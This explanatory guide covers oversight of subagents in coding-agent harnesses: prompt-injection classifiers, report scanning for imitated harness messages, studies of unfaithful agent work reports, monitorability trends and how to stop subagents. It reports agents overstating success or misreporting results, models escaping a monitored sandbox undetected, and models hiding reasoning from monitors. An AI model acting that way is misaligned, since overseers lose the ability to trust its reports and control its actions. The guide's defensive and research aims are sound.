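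Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier in response, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement went beyond memorising the examples. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

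A third evaluation could show little of what auto mode adds, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all of the attacks without it. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, which is less than one in 720. For comparison, 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, and 19.03% without it. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

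On this evidence, auto mode is clearly better than no checks and probably better than a tired person clicking "approve", but not clearly better than a careful reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Scanning the report for instructions

Claude Code has a simpler safeguard for reports. Since version 2.1.210, the harness scans every subagent's final report before the parent reads it, because the subagent may have copied text from a file or web page that the user has never seen. Anthropic describes two changes that the scan can make:

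- If part of the report imitates the harness's own messages or the start of a new turn in the conversation, the scan inserts a backslash so that the parent reads it as ordinary text.
- If the report imitates one of the harness's special tags, or mentions settings that skip permission checks, the scan adds a line at the top to say that it matched a suspicious pattern.

The scan never deletes or rewords anything, and it doesn't check whether the text is malicious or whether the report is true. A subagent that has just read Claude Code's documentation could trigger the added line with an honest summary. A misleading instruction in plain English might match no pattern.

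Pattern matching is still useful for the narrow problem of false identity. A parent should give a harness message more weight than a line in a subagent's report, so it needs to be able to tell them apart. Anthropic says the scan is no substitute for limiting what a subagent can reach. If the report leads the parent to attempt something harmful, the usual permission checks still apply to that action.

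### Is a warning enough?

When the return check flags a subagent, the parent still gets the full report, with a warning at the top. Withholding the report wouldn't undo anything the subagent did, and the report may be the quickest way for the parent to learn what needs repairing. If the flag is a false alarm, withholding the report could also waste an hour of good work. And if the parent acts on bad advice from the report, the classifier may still block the action.

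But that last safeguard covers only actions. If a flagged subagent reports that a security problem is harmless, the parent can repeat this to the user without making any tool call for the classifier to review. The user may then do something unwise that no check in Claude Code will catch.

The parent is also poorly placed to judge the warning. It hasn't seen the subagent's history, and its own brief may have caused the problem. It has to rely mainly on the report, which the suspected subagent wrote. Anthropic removes agents' explanations from the classifier's input because they might persuade it, yet it leaves the decision about a flagged report to a parent that has just read the subagent's explanation. The parent may resist persuasion better than the classifier, but neither of Anthropic's posts on auto mode reports how parents respond to these warnings.

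When the classifier is unavailable, the parent receives a request to verify the subagent's work before acting on it. This is reasonable if the subagent edited two files, but much harder to do if it ran 80 commands and the parent doesn't know which ones.

It would be better to let the parent read the report but not decide alone what happens next. The harness could also show the warning to the user and require human approval for irreversible actions until the user responds. Auto mode already returns to manual prompts after repeated blocks, and a flagged report could trigger the same fallback. If the user is away, the parent could continue only with work that is easy to undo. Whether users would tolerate this depends on how often the return check raises false alarms, which Anthropic's published error rates don't include.

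## Can the parent believe what the subagent reports?

A parent can usually believe that a subagent did some work, but it should check any important claim about what the work achieved. In a sample of coding agents' reports, more than a third contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support.

### What agents get wrong about their own work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) calls such claims unfaithful. The November study uses SWE-chat, a collection of coding-agent session logs that developers agreed to make public. The researchers started with 1,221 passages labelled as inaccurate self-reporting in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They kept a case only if the user challenged the agent's claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error,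 which left 395 claims. The table covers 339 of these, because the records for the other 56 didn't show exactly what was wrong.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after passing 225 tests, but it had pushed the changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported "All clean" from a line of output that showed only that a check had run |
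| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence, although no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health result was for an older version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

Agents overstate success in several ways. In 110 claims, the agent had left part of the job unfinished, such as when it updated one form but not the separate controls on the same page. In 71, the work failed under a condition it was supposed to handle. One agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again, but the search page still requested only 100. In another 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real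 program, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the next attempt.

The agents in these cases had mostly done real work. They had edited the files, run the tests and pushed the changes, but then claimed more than that work established. So a parent that looks for signs of honest effort will find them in many unfaithful reports.

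In the audio case, the agent also delegated an assessment. The subagent suggested that the component might be at fault, and the agent stated this as fact in its final report. The agent introduced this error, so a careful subagent doesn't guarantee that the user gets an accurate account.

The true share of overstated success may be lower than 69.3%, because the study started with errors that users had noticed. Users find out that a feature is broken as soon as they try it, but they may never discover that the explanation for an old bug was wrong.

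### How common the problem is, and what it costs

To measure how often this happens, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of sessions and took one report from each. One researcher compared the claims in 435 reports with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those contained more than one. They didn't count a claim as unfaithful just because the agent hadn't tested it.

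Fixing an error took an average of 4.29 further user messages, about 35 tool calls and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took very long. The time doesn't include the user's reading and thinking. Much of the effort went into finishing the work rather than correcting the report. In the case of the wrong repository, the agent had to find the right one, push the changes again and check that they had arrived.

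Agents seldom corrected their own errors until a user complained. Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 coding sessions for problems of any kind that led users to object. Among the 1,504 problems with a visible resolution, the agent fixed 91.49% after the user pushed back and only 2.99% on its own. The sample over-represents problems that users complained about, because the researchers found problems through users' objections. Over the period studied, problems per user message fell, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them.

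Most of these reports went to people, not to parent agents. Yang and colleagues leave reports from subagents to future research, so 37% is not a measured error rate for subagents.

### A parent with five subagents

If the same rate applied to subagents, each report would have a 37.24% chance of being unfaithful. Assuming independent errors, a parent that launched five subagents would receive five faithful reports in about 10% of runs (0.6276⁵). The other 90% would include at least one unfaithful report, and the average across all runs would be nearly two.

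The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because the five subagents usually share a model, a codebase and a parent that writes their briefs. Suppose half of all runs are easy, with a 10% chance that each report is unfaithful, and half are hard, with a 64% chance. The average is still 37%, but only about 70% of runs would include an unfaithful report. In the hard runs, about three of the five reports would be unfaithful, so the parent couldn't rely on the majority.

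When subagents work in sequence, later agents build on earlier output, so one early mistake can grow instead of staying in a single report. *Maat* (2026) describes this problem and proposes checks at each handoff.

The 37% rate may also be wrong for subagents. It could be too high, because the sampled reports averaged almost six checkable claims, and a subagent with a small task makes fewer. The SWE-chat sessions that Tang and colleagues used also date from January to April 2026, and newer models may report more accurately. But parents often give subtasks to cheaper models, which may report less accurately. The study could also have missed errors, because it didn't analyze some claims and couldn't settle others from the records.

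*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) comes closer to agents reporting to other agents. It rechecked ten fixes that agents in a live multi-agent system had declared successful, and 40% of the claims about code failed the check. Some of those agents may have made the right fix but named the wrong file. Ten claims are too few to estimate a rate, but they show how an error could spread. An agent that reads about a new safeguard may drop its own precautions, even if the safeguard doesn't work.

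### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check a report against the preceding transcript. The model first picks out the claims that the records could confirm or contradict. It then looks for four kinds of problem, based on the categories in the table, and returns a verdict on each claim with a quotation, the evidence and a reason. The baseline used the same model and material, with only an instruction to find unfaithful claims.

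The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. Precision is the share of flagged claims that were unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims the method flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.93% | 86.98% | 93.06% |
| Baseline | 78.75% | 59.71% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall in one score, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector's lead of about 13 points understates how many more unfaithful claims it catches, because most claims were faithful and both methods handled those well. The published rates imply that about 480 claims were unfaithful, of which FaithDetector missed around 60 and the baseline nearly 200. FaithDetector also raised roughly 40 false alarms, compared with 80 for the baseline.

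In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scroll, which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the saved code loaded more only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector caught the false claim and the baseline didn't. FaithDetector also flagged a claim that an installation command had created a certain file. The agent hadn't looked at the file afterwards, but the command normally creates it, and the researchers accepted the claim. A parent that demanded this level of proof would waste some of its budget confirming ordinary things.

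These scores may be somewhat too high. The researchers acknowledge that their labels and the detector could share errors. The test sessions also came from the same collection as those used for the categories, though the two sets didn't overlap.

FaithDetector needs the complete transcript up to the report, including the tool results. The harness usually has this transcript, but the parent doesn't. The harness could run such a detector when the subagent finishes and pass the flagged claims to the parent along with the report. This would add only a few sentences to the parent's context, although another model would have to process the whole transcript. Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether these warnings lead to better decisions.

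Even a perfect detector of this kind would have missed the error in the branch-deletion example. The user's condition about confirmation never reached the subagent, so its transcript supports its report, "Done", even though the deletion was wrong.

### Do agents check each other's claims?

Agents seem to check each other's claims very rarely unless something makes them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with agents in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. It found no case where an agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim, though agents sometimes repeated a calculation. In one run, the lead agent accepted website text quoted by another agent and filed its answer with the remark "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions", without opening any of the sources.

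The agents in this study worked for different people or organisations and often couldn't open each other's files, so some checks were harder than they would be for a parent. But a parent may have even less reason for suspicion, because its subagents work for the same user. The researchers also relied partly on automatic labels, which could have missed a few checks. The checks they did find happened because the setup forced them. For example, one program compared two results and returned "FAIL" with the size of the difference.

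Models are much more willing to check when they are offered the option. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) gave seven models a series of decisions about unreliable partners, with stated odds and prices. In 74 of the 324 scenarios, the model could first pay to test one of two partners. Testing was worth the price in 42 of these scenarios and not in the other 32. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of those 32, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests couldn't have improved any later decision, even if they had been free. Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped 8 of the 42 worthwhile tests. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best action at every stage in 96.9% of all 324 scenarios.

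These results are compatible with those of Shekkizhar and colleagues, because the models in one study had to think of checking by themselves, while those in the other chose it from a list. A harness or brief should therefore specify which claims the parent must check and which it can accept. An instruction to "verify everything" could produce many checks whose results make no difference.

Agents may also report more honestly when they know someone can check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined customer-service agents that had failed at their tasks. The agents falsely claimed success in almost half of the failures on airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of those on telephone support, where a simulated customer could check the result. The 3% figure comes from a single type of task with 15 false claims, and other differences between the tasks could explain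 the gap.

### One lying scout among four

Anthropic tested what happens when one source is unreliable from the start. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see. It had to rely on scripted messages from four scouts, who described overlapping parts of the world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decisions. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but a lie would eventually contradict the honest scouts' reports.

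Anthropic compared the models with two simple strategies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, even when they conflict. "Learn who lies" drops a scout once its reports have contradicted those of two others. Newer models came closer to the second strategy. As the lying became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. If every decision was between two routes, guessing would have been correct 50% of the time.

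The listener could catch the liar only because the scouts' reports overlapped. Parents usually try to avoid overlap because it duplicates work. If five subagents research five separate topics, a false claim in one report won't conflict with anything in the others. For an important question, a parent could create overlap deliberately by assigning it to two subagents, preferably with different sources or methods.

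The experiment is also an imperfect model of delegation because a subagent that overstates its success usually doesn't lie consistently, and any of the others may overstate theirs too. Learning which subagents to distrust helps less when all of them are right most of the time and wrong occasionally. Anthropic points out that more suspicion in general wouldn't solve the problem either, because a parent that discounts every unusual report will also ignore the one subagent that has found the decisive fact.

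### When the harness causes the false report

Sometimes the subagent reports nothing false, but the software that carries its output has a fault. Anthropic's documentation lists several such faults in Claude Code, all fixed by July 2026.

| Fault | Fixed in version | What happens now |
|---|---|---|
| A server error ended the run, and the parent received the error text as findings | 2.1.199 | The parent learns of the failure and gets any partial output |
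| A foreground subagent had called tools but written nothing when an error stopped it, and the parent received an empty "partial result" | 2.1.200 | The call fails with an explicit error |
| A subagent with its own copy of the repository could run commands in the main copy | 2.1.203 | The command fails with an error |
| A resumed subagent still appeared as failed or completed | 2.1.205 | It appears as running |
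| Every tool name in a definition was wrong, and the subagent started with no tools | 2.1.208 | The harness refuses to launch it and lists the names |
| Claude stated results for a background subagent that was still running | 2.1.211 | Claude waits for the notification that the subagent has finished |

The fault with the repository copies is the hardest to detect from a report, because a subagent could unknowingly run the tests on the wrong code and accurately report that they passed.

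Harness faults are easier to fix than a model's habits, because a correction to ordinary software applies to every later run. But the fix for error text introduced the empty partial result, which took another version to remove. Developers who build their own harness should have it mark every result with a status, such as finished, failed, cut off or still running, so that the parent doesn't have to infer the status from the text.

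### Five ways to check a report

| Method | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the tests | Computing time, and few tokens if only failures come back | Anything the tests don't cover |
| Inspect the changed files | Tokens in proportion to the changes | Missing edits elsewhere, and the state of outside systems |
| Demand evidence for each claim | A longer report, and a lookup for each claim | Omissions, and real evidence for a narrower claim |
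| Use a separate checker | Another model run, often over the whole transcript | Errors the checker shares, and anything outside its criteria |
| Sample transcripts | Up to tens of thousands of tokens for each one | Whatever is in the transcripts nobody reads |

Rerunning the tests is the best first step when the subagent has written code, because the result doesn't depend on what the subagent claims. The harness should run the tests and return only the failures, so that the log doesn't fill the parent's context. If the parent delegates the rerun, it gets another report that it has to trust. The parent should also check whether the subagent changed the tests. But a rerun would miss many unfaithful claims. It would not have caught the agent that pushed to the wrong repository, for example, because that agent's 225 tests really did pass.

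That error would have been visible on the code host, where the user could see that the pull request hadn't changed. The parent should check the requested work where the user will look for it. For a code change, this means reading the edited files and comparing them with the request. A list of edits won't show what the subagent forgot, such as the page controls in the earlier example, unless the parent also knows which other files matter. For a deployment, the parent has to query the running system for its version.

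Research tasks often leave no files to inspect, so the parent has to ask for evidence. In *AI Agent Delegation Is a Checking Problem, Not a Capability Problem*, Bradshaw (2026) recommends evidence that an agent can't produce just by asserting something, such as a working link, a count or a value traced to its source. This is personal advice and not a tested result, but the reasoning is sound, because an agent can write "all figures verified" without checking any of them.

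*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) turns this idea into a procedure. The agent submits each claim with a type of evidence and an exact location. Ordinary software fetches the source and compares exact values, such as a stored amount. If the claim requires interpretation, a separate model receives only the claim and the cited passage. If the software can't retrieve the source, it rejects the claim and returns the reason to the agent.

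Genuine evidence can still prove too little. The agent that reported "All clean" could have accurately quoted the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." But the parent would have had to know that this line can appear even when the check finds errors. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent should also report which version it checked, under what conditions, and what remains unverified. For the plugin, the agent would report that the test with the stand-in succeeded and that nobody had yet tried the real program.

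A parent that passes on a subagent's report should include what remains unverified. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) found that handoffs can keep a claim that someone authorised an action but drop the fact that nobody had verified it. Later agents then approved risky actions much more often. Rewording the handoff helped some models but not others, so the paper recommends attaching the verification status to each claim as a separate field that software can check. A claim marked "unverified" would then keep that mark through several levels of subagents.

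A separate checker can find contradictions that the parent has no room to look for, but checkers vary a lot in quality. Advani asked five models to tell false claims of success from real ones. Confident closing messages swayed the models, and the best setup, which removed those messages, scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When each method could flag 10% of the conversations for review, a simple text classifier trained on labelled examples caught 72% of the false claims, while the best model caught 13%. However, half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it lost much of its accuracy when moved between airline and retail tasks.

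The models in that test, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old. GPT-6 Astra found about 60% of unfaithful claims in FaithDetector's baseline with only a one-line request, and 87% with specific things to look for. The tasks in the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. But the gap between 60% and 87% fits the warning in Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) that a checker told only to decide whether work is "good" will approve almost anything. Anthropic also recommends limiting how many times work can go back and forth between the checker and the subagent, because a subagent that can't fix the problem may otherwise keep trying forever. When they reach the limit, a person can decide what to do, or the parent can accept the best attempt with its faults listed.

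Reading a sample of transcripts is a poor way to protect a single run. If two of five reports are unfaithful, a parent that reads one transcript at random has a 40% chance of picking an unfaithful one, and a parent that reads two has a 70% chance of picking at least one. Even then, the parent has to notice the error. Sampling is more useful for learning how far to trust a type of subagent. A developer who reads 50 transcripts and finds errors behind 37% of the reports can estimate that the true rate is probably between about 24% and 50%, which is enough to decide whether that type needs routine checks.

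The parent can't run every check on every claim. A check is worthwhile if *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that the claim is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check reveals this, *L* is the loss it would prevent and *c* is the resources the check uses. The rates from FaithDetector's test imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful. At that rate, a 2,000-token check that catches half of such errors is worthwhile if an undetected error would waste more than 20,000 tokens. A miscounted to-do list probably wouldn't waste that much, but a fix that never reached the pull request easily could. If an error could destroy a colleague's unfinished work, a few thousand tokens hardly matter, and the parent should check before the subagent acts.

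## What should be recorded, and how can a subagent be stopped?

The harness should record enough to trace each action to the subagent's brief, and the brief to the user's request. It should also be able to stop a subagent and everything that subagent has started.

### What a record has to contain

| Item | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Identifiers of the parent and the subagent | Which agent launched which, and which of them took an action |
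| The brief, word for word | Whether the user's conditions reached the subagent |
| The permissions granted | Whether a narrower scope would have prevented the action |
| The model that ran | Whether a weaker model than planned did the work |
| Tool calls and their results | What the subagent did and what it saw |
| Approvals and refusals | Who allowed an action, and what they knew at the time |
| The report, word for word | What the parent knew about the work |
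| The parent's use of the report | Which later decisions relied on it |

In the branch-deletion example, an investigator would need the user's request as well as the brief to spot the missing condition.

The log should identify each subagent by a unique ID, because names can be reused. In Claude Code, a new agent can take an earlier agent's name, and since version 2.1.199 the harness has blocked messages to a name that now belongs to a different agent. A log entry that lists only "reviewer" could refer to either agent. Resuming a subagent starts a new run under the same ID, so the log should also number the runs.

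The harness should record the model each subagent ran on as well as the one in its settings, because the two can differ. Claude Code checks several places for a model setting, not only the subagent's definition file, and if the organisation doesn't allow the chosen model, the subagent runs on the inherited one instead. Before version 2.1.211, a subagent could also switch models when it resumed if its parent had specifically chosen a model for it at launch.

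The hardest thing to record is how the parent used a subagent's report. The parent's transcript shows the report arriving and what the parent did next, but not which claims the parent relied on. The harness could require the parent to name the report behind each important decision. This would still be the parent's own account, but it would help an investigator decide where to look first.

### An invented trace

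This trace continues the parser example, with A1 and A2 as the subagents' identifiers.

| Event | Time | Agent (parent) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 | Main | The user asks for a fix to the parser |
| 2 | 14:05 | Main | Launches A1 on a cheaper model. Brief: "Run the parser's tests and list the failures." Scope: read the repository, run tests, 60 calls |
| 3 | 14:05 | Main | Launches A2 on its own model. Brief: "Find out how the library escapes quotation marks." Scope: fetch pages from the library's website, 50 calls |
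| 4 | 14:08 | A1 (Main) | Runs the tests. Result: 3 failed, 210 passed, 12 skipped because a package is missing |
| 5 | 14:09 | A1 (Main) | Reports: "Three tests fail, all in read_token." |
| 6 | 14:11 | A2 (Main) | Fetches two pages. Reports: "Version 3 doubles the quotation mark", with a link |
| 7 | 14:13 | Main | Asks to edit read_token, citing events 5 and 6. The user approves |
| 8 | 14:20 | Main | Reruns the three tests, which pass, and tells the user that the parser passes all its tests |

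The last claim is unfounded because 12 of the tests never ran. A1 saw this in event 4 but left it out of its report in event 5. The brief in event 2 is partly responsible, since A1 was asked only for failures. If the harness had kept only the main agent's conversation, an investigator would see that the main agent overstated its success and might try to fix the wrong agent.

Event 7 also shows that the user approved the edit based on an incomplete report. The edit may still be correct, but somebody should install the package and run the other 12 tests before relying on it.

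### What Claude Code and Codex keep

In Claude Code, the name of each subagent's transcript file includes the subagent's identifier. The file doesn't change when the harness summarises the main conversation. If the subagent's own context fills up, the file records when the harness compacted it and how many tokens it held, so a reader can tell when the subagent began working from a summary.

Transcripts are deleted after 30 days by default, which can be too soon. If the colleague in the branch example returned from five weeks' leave to find the branch missing, the transcript would be gone too. Git prints the identifier of a branch's last commit when it deletes the local copy, so if that copy was up to date, the transcript would have contained what the colleague needed to restore the work.

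Claude Code shows running subagents as a tree. Each row gives the number of subagents below it, and opening a row shows that subagent's siblings and direct children. As Anthropic described the task list in July 2026, finished background subagents stay on it for a while, but those that fail or that the user stops disappear. The transcripts of failed subagents are usually the most worth reading, so users need to know that those files still exist.

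Developers can also attach hooks, small programs that the harness runs at set moments, including when a subagent starts or stops. A start hook could log each launch, and a stop hook could copy the transcript to an archive before the 30 days are up. The harness runs the hooks, so the log doesn't depend on a model to write it.

In Codex, the user can switch between agent threads in the terminal and inspect each one. As of June 2026, Codex's extension for code editors didn't show subagents' activity. OpenAI also described an experimental feature in which Codex launches one subagent for each row of a spreadsheet, and each subagent must submit its result exactly once. The output file records every row's status, last error and result. If a subagent exits without submitting a result, Codex marks its row with an error, which distinguishes a missing result from an empty one.

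### A common format

Companies that use several agent products need to combine the records from each. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides a common format for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, which records when one operation started and ended and which operation caused it. Linked this way, spans form a tree that can represent a parent agent, its subagents and their tool calls.

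OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets standard names for details such as the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested, the model that answered, and the tokens used. Recording the text of instructions and messages is optional, and developers have to switch it on. A default trace could show that A1 ran for four minutes on a cheaper model, but not that it was told to report only failures or that it left the skipped tests out of its report.

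These conventions are still unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, labelled "Development", and had made no official release by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). Developers are adopting them anyway. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, notes that Claude Code already fills in several of the standard fields, including the conversation, the model and the tool. In November, OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) described using a team of agents to add the conventions to other frameworks, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

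Without shared names, information can be recorded but not appear on a user's dashboard. This happens in Drupal, a website-building system. Its AI tools mark calls from a parent and its subagents with a common tag, but the tag's format is undocumented, so every program that displays the records has to work out the grouping for itself. In the discussion *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a developer points out that no existing viewer reads the newest tag.

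### Who should read the records

A user may want to know what a subagent is doing now, a monitor looks for actions to stop, and a developer wants to find the cause of a past failure. The parent should rarely read a full transcript, since doing so would fill its context.

This can happen by accident. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026), an essay on the software engineer Martin Fowler's site, describes a Claude Code session with four subagents running. The parent suggested checking on them, and Garg agreed. The tool returned one background subagent's entire raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, instead of a short status message. A second check did the same.

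The transcripts then stayed in the parent's context for every later step. If a check adds 40,000 tokens and the parent makes 30 more model calls, it adds 1.2 million input tokens in total, mostly billed at the cached rate. Garg worries more about how the clutter affects the parent's attention.

Garg asked the parent to assess the session, and its assessment was that the status checks had used more tokens than the work its subagents had duplicated. He had no token counts for individual calls, so he treats this ranking as a hypothesis. But the status checks did put full transcripts into the parent's context, and they didn't need to. He added a rule to the project's instruction file against fetching a full transcript to answer a small question. A better fix would be a status tool that can return only a few fixed fields, such as "running, 25 of 60 calls used, last action: ran tests", because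 then a status check couldn't fetch a full transcript even if the parent didn't follow the rule.

People can't read everything either. If twenty subagents each produce 60,000 tokens, that is about 900,000 words in total, which would take a person about 60 hours to read. The table compares the alternatives.

| Method | Most useful for | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading everything | Serious incidents, and trials of a new type of subagent | Hours of reading | Readers get tired and skim |
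| Summaries | Following a long run | Another model call for each transcript | A summary can leave out the same detail as the report |
| Alerts | Stopping harm while it is happening | A monitor that runs all the time | False alarms, and problems nobody anticipated |
| Searches after the event | Finding a cause, and other cases like it | Storage and consistent identifiers | The harm has already happened |

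A summary of A1's transcript might well include only that it ran the tests and found three failures, leaving out the skipped tests as A1's own report did. A search is more useful once somebody knows what went wrong. A developer could search a month of transcripts for "skipped" to find other reports that left out tests.

Of these methods, only alerts are designed to work in time to prevent harm. In 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests and added real-time monitoring before resuming them, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For ordinary delegation, it seems best to reserve alerts for actions that are hard to undo, keep searchable records of other actions, and read whole transcripts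 only after a serious failure or in a small sample of cases.

### Privacy

A transcript contains whatever the subagent read, which may include customer records, private messages or a password that a command printed. Access to the transcript should therefore be at least as strict as access to the data in it. This is easy to overlook on a user's own machine, where Claude Code's transcripts are ordinary files that other programs running under the user's account can normally open.

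Keeping records longer helps investigators but prolongs this risk. One compromise is to keep event data (identifiers, times, tools, permissions and approvals) for, say, a year and message text for a month. OpenTelemetry would make this fairly easy because it separates standard fields from optional message text.

Developers of agents have a similar choice about their customers' sessions. Anthropic monitors patterns of decisions but not the contents of conversations. These records could show that an update had doubled the number of blocked actions, but not whether the blocks were right or whether a brief had dropped a condition the user had set, because checking either requires the text.

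### When models write down less of their reasoning

Many transcripts include reasoning, the text a model writes while it works out what to do. Reasoning can show why a subagent deleted a branch, which the command alone can't. But reasoning is becoming less informative. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reported that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

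A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models could solve six-minute problems at most. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models omit things in normal use.

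An investigator should treat a subagent's reasoning as a clue. A plan to ignore the brief warrants an alert, but finding nothing suspicious is less reassuring than it would have been a year ago, particularly for small subtasks that a model can now solve without writing anything down. Tool calls and results are a more reliable basis for the record because the harness logs them whether or not the model explains them.

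But a monitor can have a complete list of actions and still fail to recognise a bad one. In another of the institute's tests, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards off and excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so about 16% of all runs ended in an unnoticed escape. The monitor is still useful, because it caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. But firm permissions matter more if monitors miss more.

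### Stopping a subagent and everything below it

To stop a subagent, the harness makes no more model calls for it and runs no more of its tool calls. This doesn't undo what the subagent has already done. If the user in the branch example had stopped the subagent after four remote deletions, the other five branches would have survived, but the four would still be gone.

The subagent may also have launched others. If the harness ends only the reviewer's loop, the six checkers that the reviewer launched can keep working with nobody to report to. To stop the whole subtree, the harness should:

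1. mark the reviewer as cancelled and refuse any new launches below it;
2. use the recorded identifiers to find every subagent below it;
3. cancel their model calls, refuse their tool calls and withdraw their permissions;
4. end any programs they started;
5. record what each one was doing, including commands whose outcome is unknown.

The harness should block new launches before it lists the subagents. Otherwise, a checker could launch another subagent in between, and the harness would miss it. DelegateGuard has a good safeguard for the third step. Before each action, it checks that nobody has cancelled any grant further up the chain.

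In Claude Code, a user can stop a subagent by pressing a key in the task list, and the parent can stop it with a tool. Anthropic's July documentation covers stopping a single subagent but not what happens to any subagents it launched, so a user should check afterwards whether those are still running. In Codex, the documented method in June was to ask Codex to stop the subagent. This depends on the parent model, which is a problem if the parent is busy or has misunderstood the situation. Users should always be able to stop agents without relying on a model.

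### Subagents and programs that keep running

A subagent can still be running after its parent finishes normally. Suppose a reviewer launches a checker in the background and finishes first. The harness could make the reviewer wait, stop the checker, or hand the checker over to the main agent. Handing it over preserves the checker's work, but the main agent then gets a report on a task it didn't set, so the harness should attach the original brief. Claude Code lets the main agent resume such a subagent directly. The subagent keeps its original nesting depth, so changing its parent doesn't let it launch extra levels of subagents.

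Ordinary programs can also keep running after the subagent that started them has stopped. If a subagent starts a web server to test a page and the server is left running, the next subagent may find that the server's network port is in use, or test the old version of the page without realising it. The harness should keep track of the programs each subagent starts so that it can end them together. Similarly, when a subagent finishes, Claude Code disconnects the outside tool servers set up in that subagent's definition.

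Stopping a subagent at the wrong moment can cause damage. In Garg's session, one subagent ran a Git command that temporarily sets aside all uncommitted changes, then a second command that restores them, while the other subagents were editing files in the same folder. Nothing went wrong, but if somebody had stopped that subagent between the two commands, the others' edits could have disappeared from the folder. Giving each subagent that edits files its own copy of the repository prevents this. Claude Code automatically deletes the copy if the subagent changed nothing. If a stopped subagent did make changes, the user can review them before deciding what to keep.

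### Resuming after a stop

In Claude Code, a parent that stopped a subagent can restart it by sending it a message. If the user stopped the subagent, the harness (since version 2.1.191) rejects the message and notifies the parent that somebody cancelled the subagent. The user can lift the stop by typing into the subagent's transcript. This is the right design, because the stop button would be almost useless if the parent could reverse the user's decision. But the parent could presumably still launch a new subagent with the same brief, so the user should also tell the parent why they stopped the first one.

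A resumed subagent's history may be out of date. Someone may have edited the files in the meantime, or the last command may have finished after the stop. The subagent should check both before it continues, or it may repeat a step that can't safely happen twice, such as sending an email.

### Limits on steps, time and tokens

To stop a subagent automatically when nobody is watching, a harness needs a time limit and either a step or a token limit. A step or token limit won't interrupt a command that never finishes, because the subagent takes no steps and uses no tokens while it waits. A time limit will stop the subagent in that case, but a subagent that works quickly can use a great many tokens before the time runs out.

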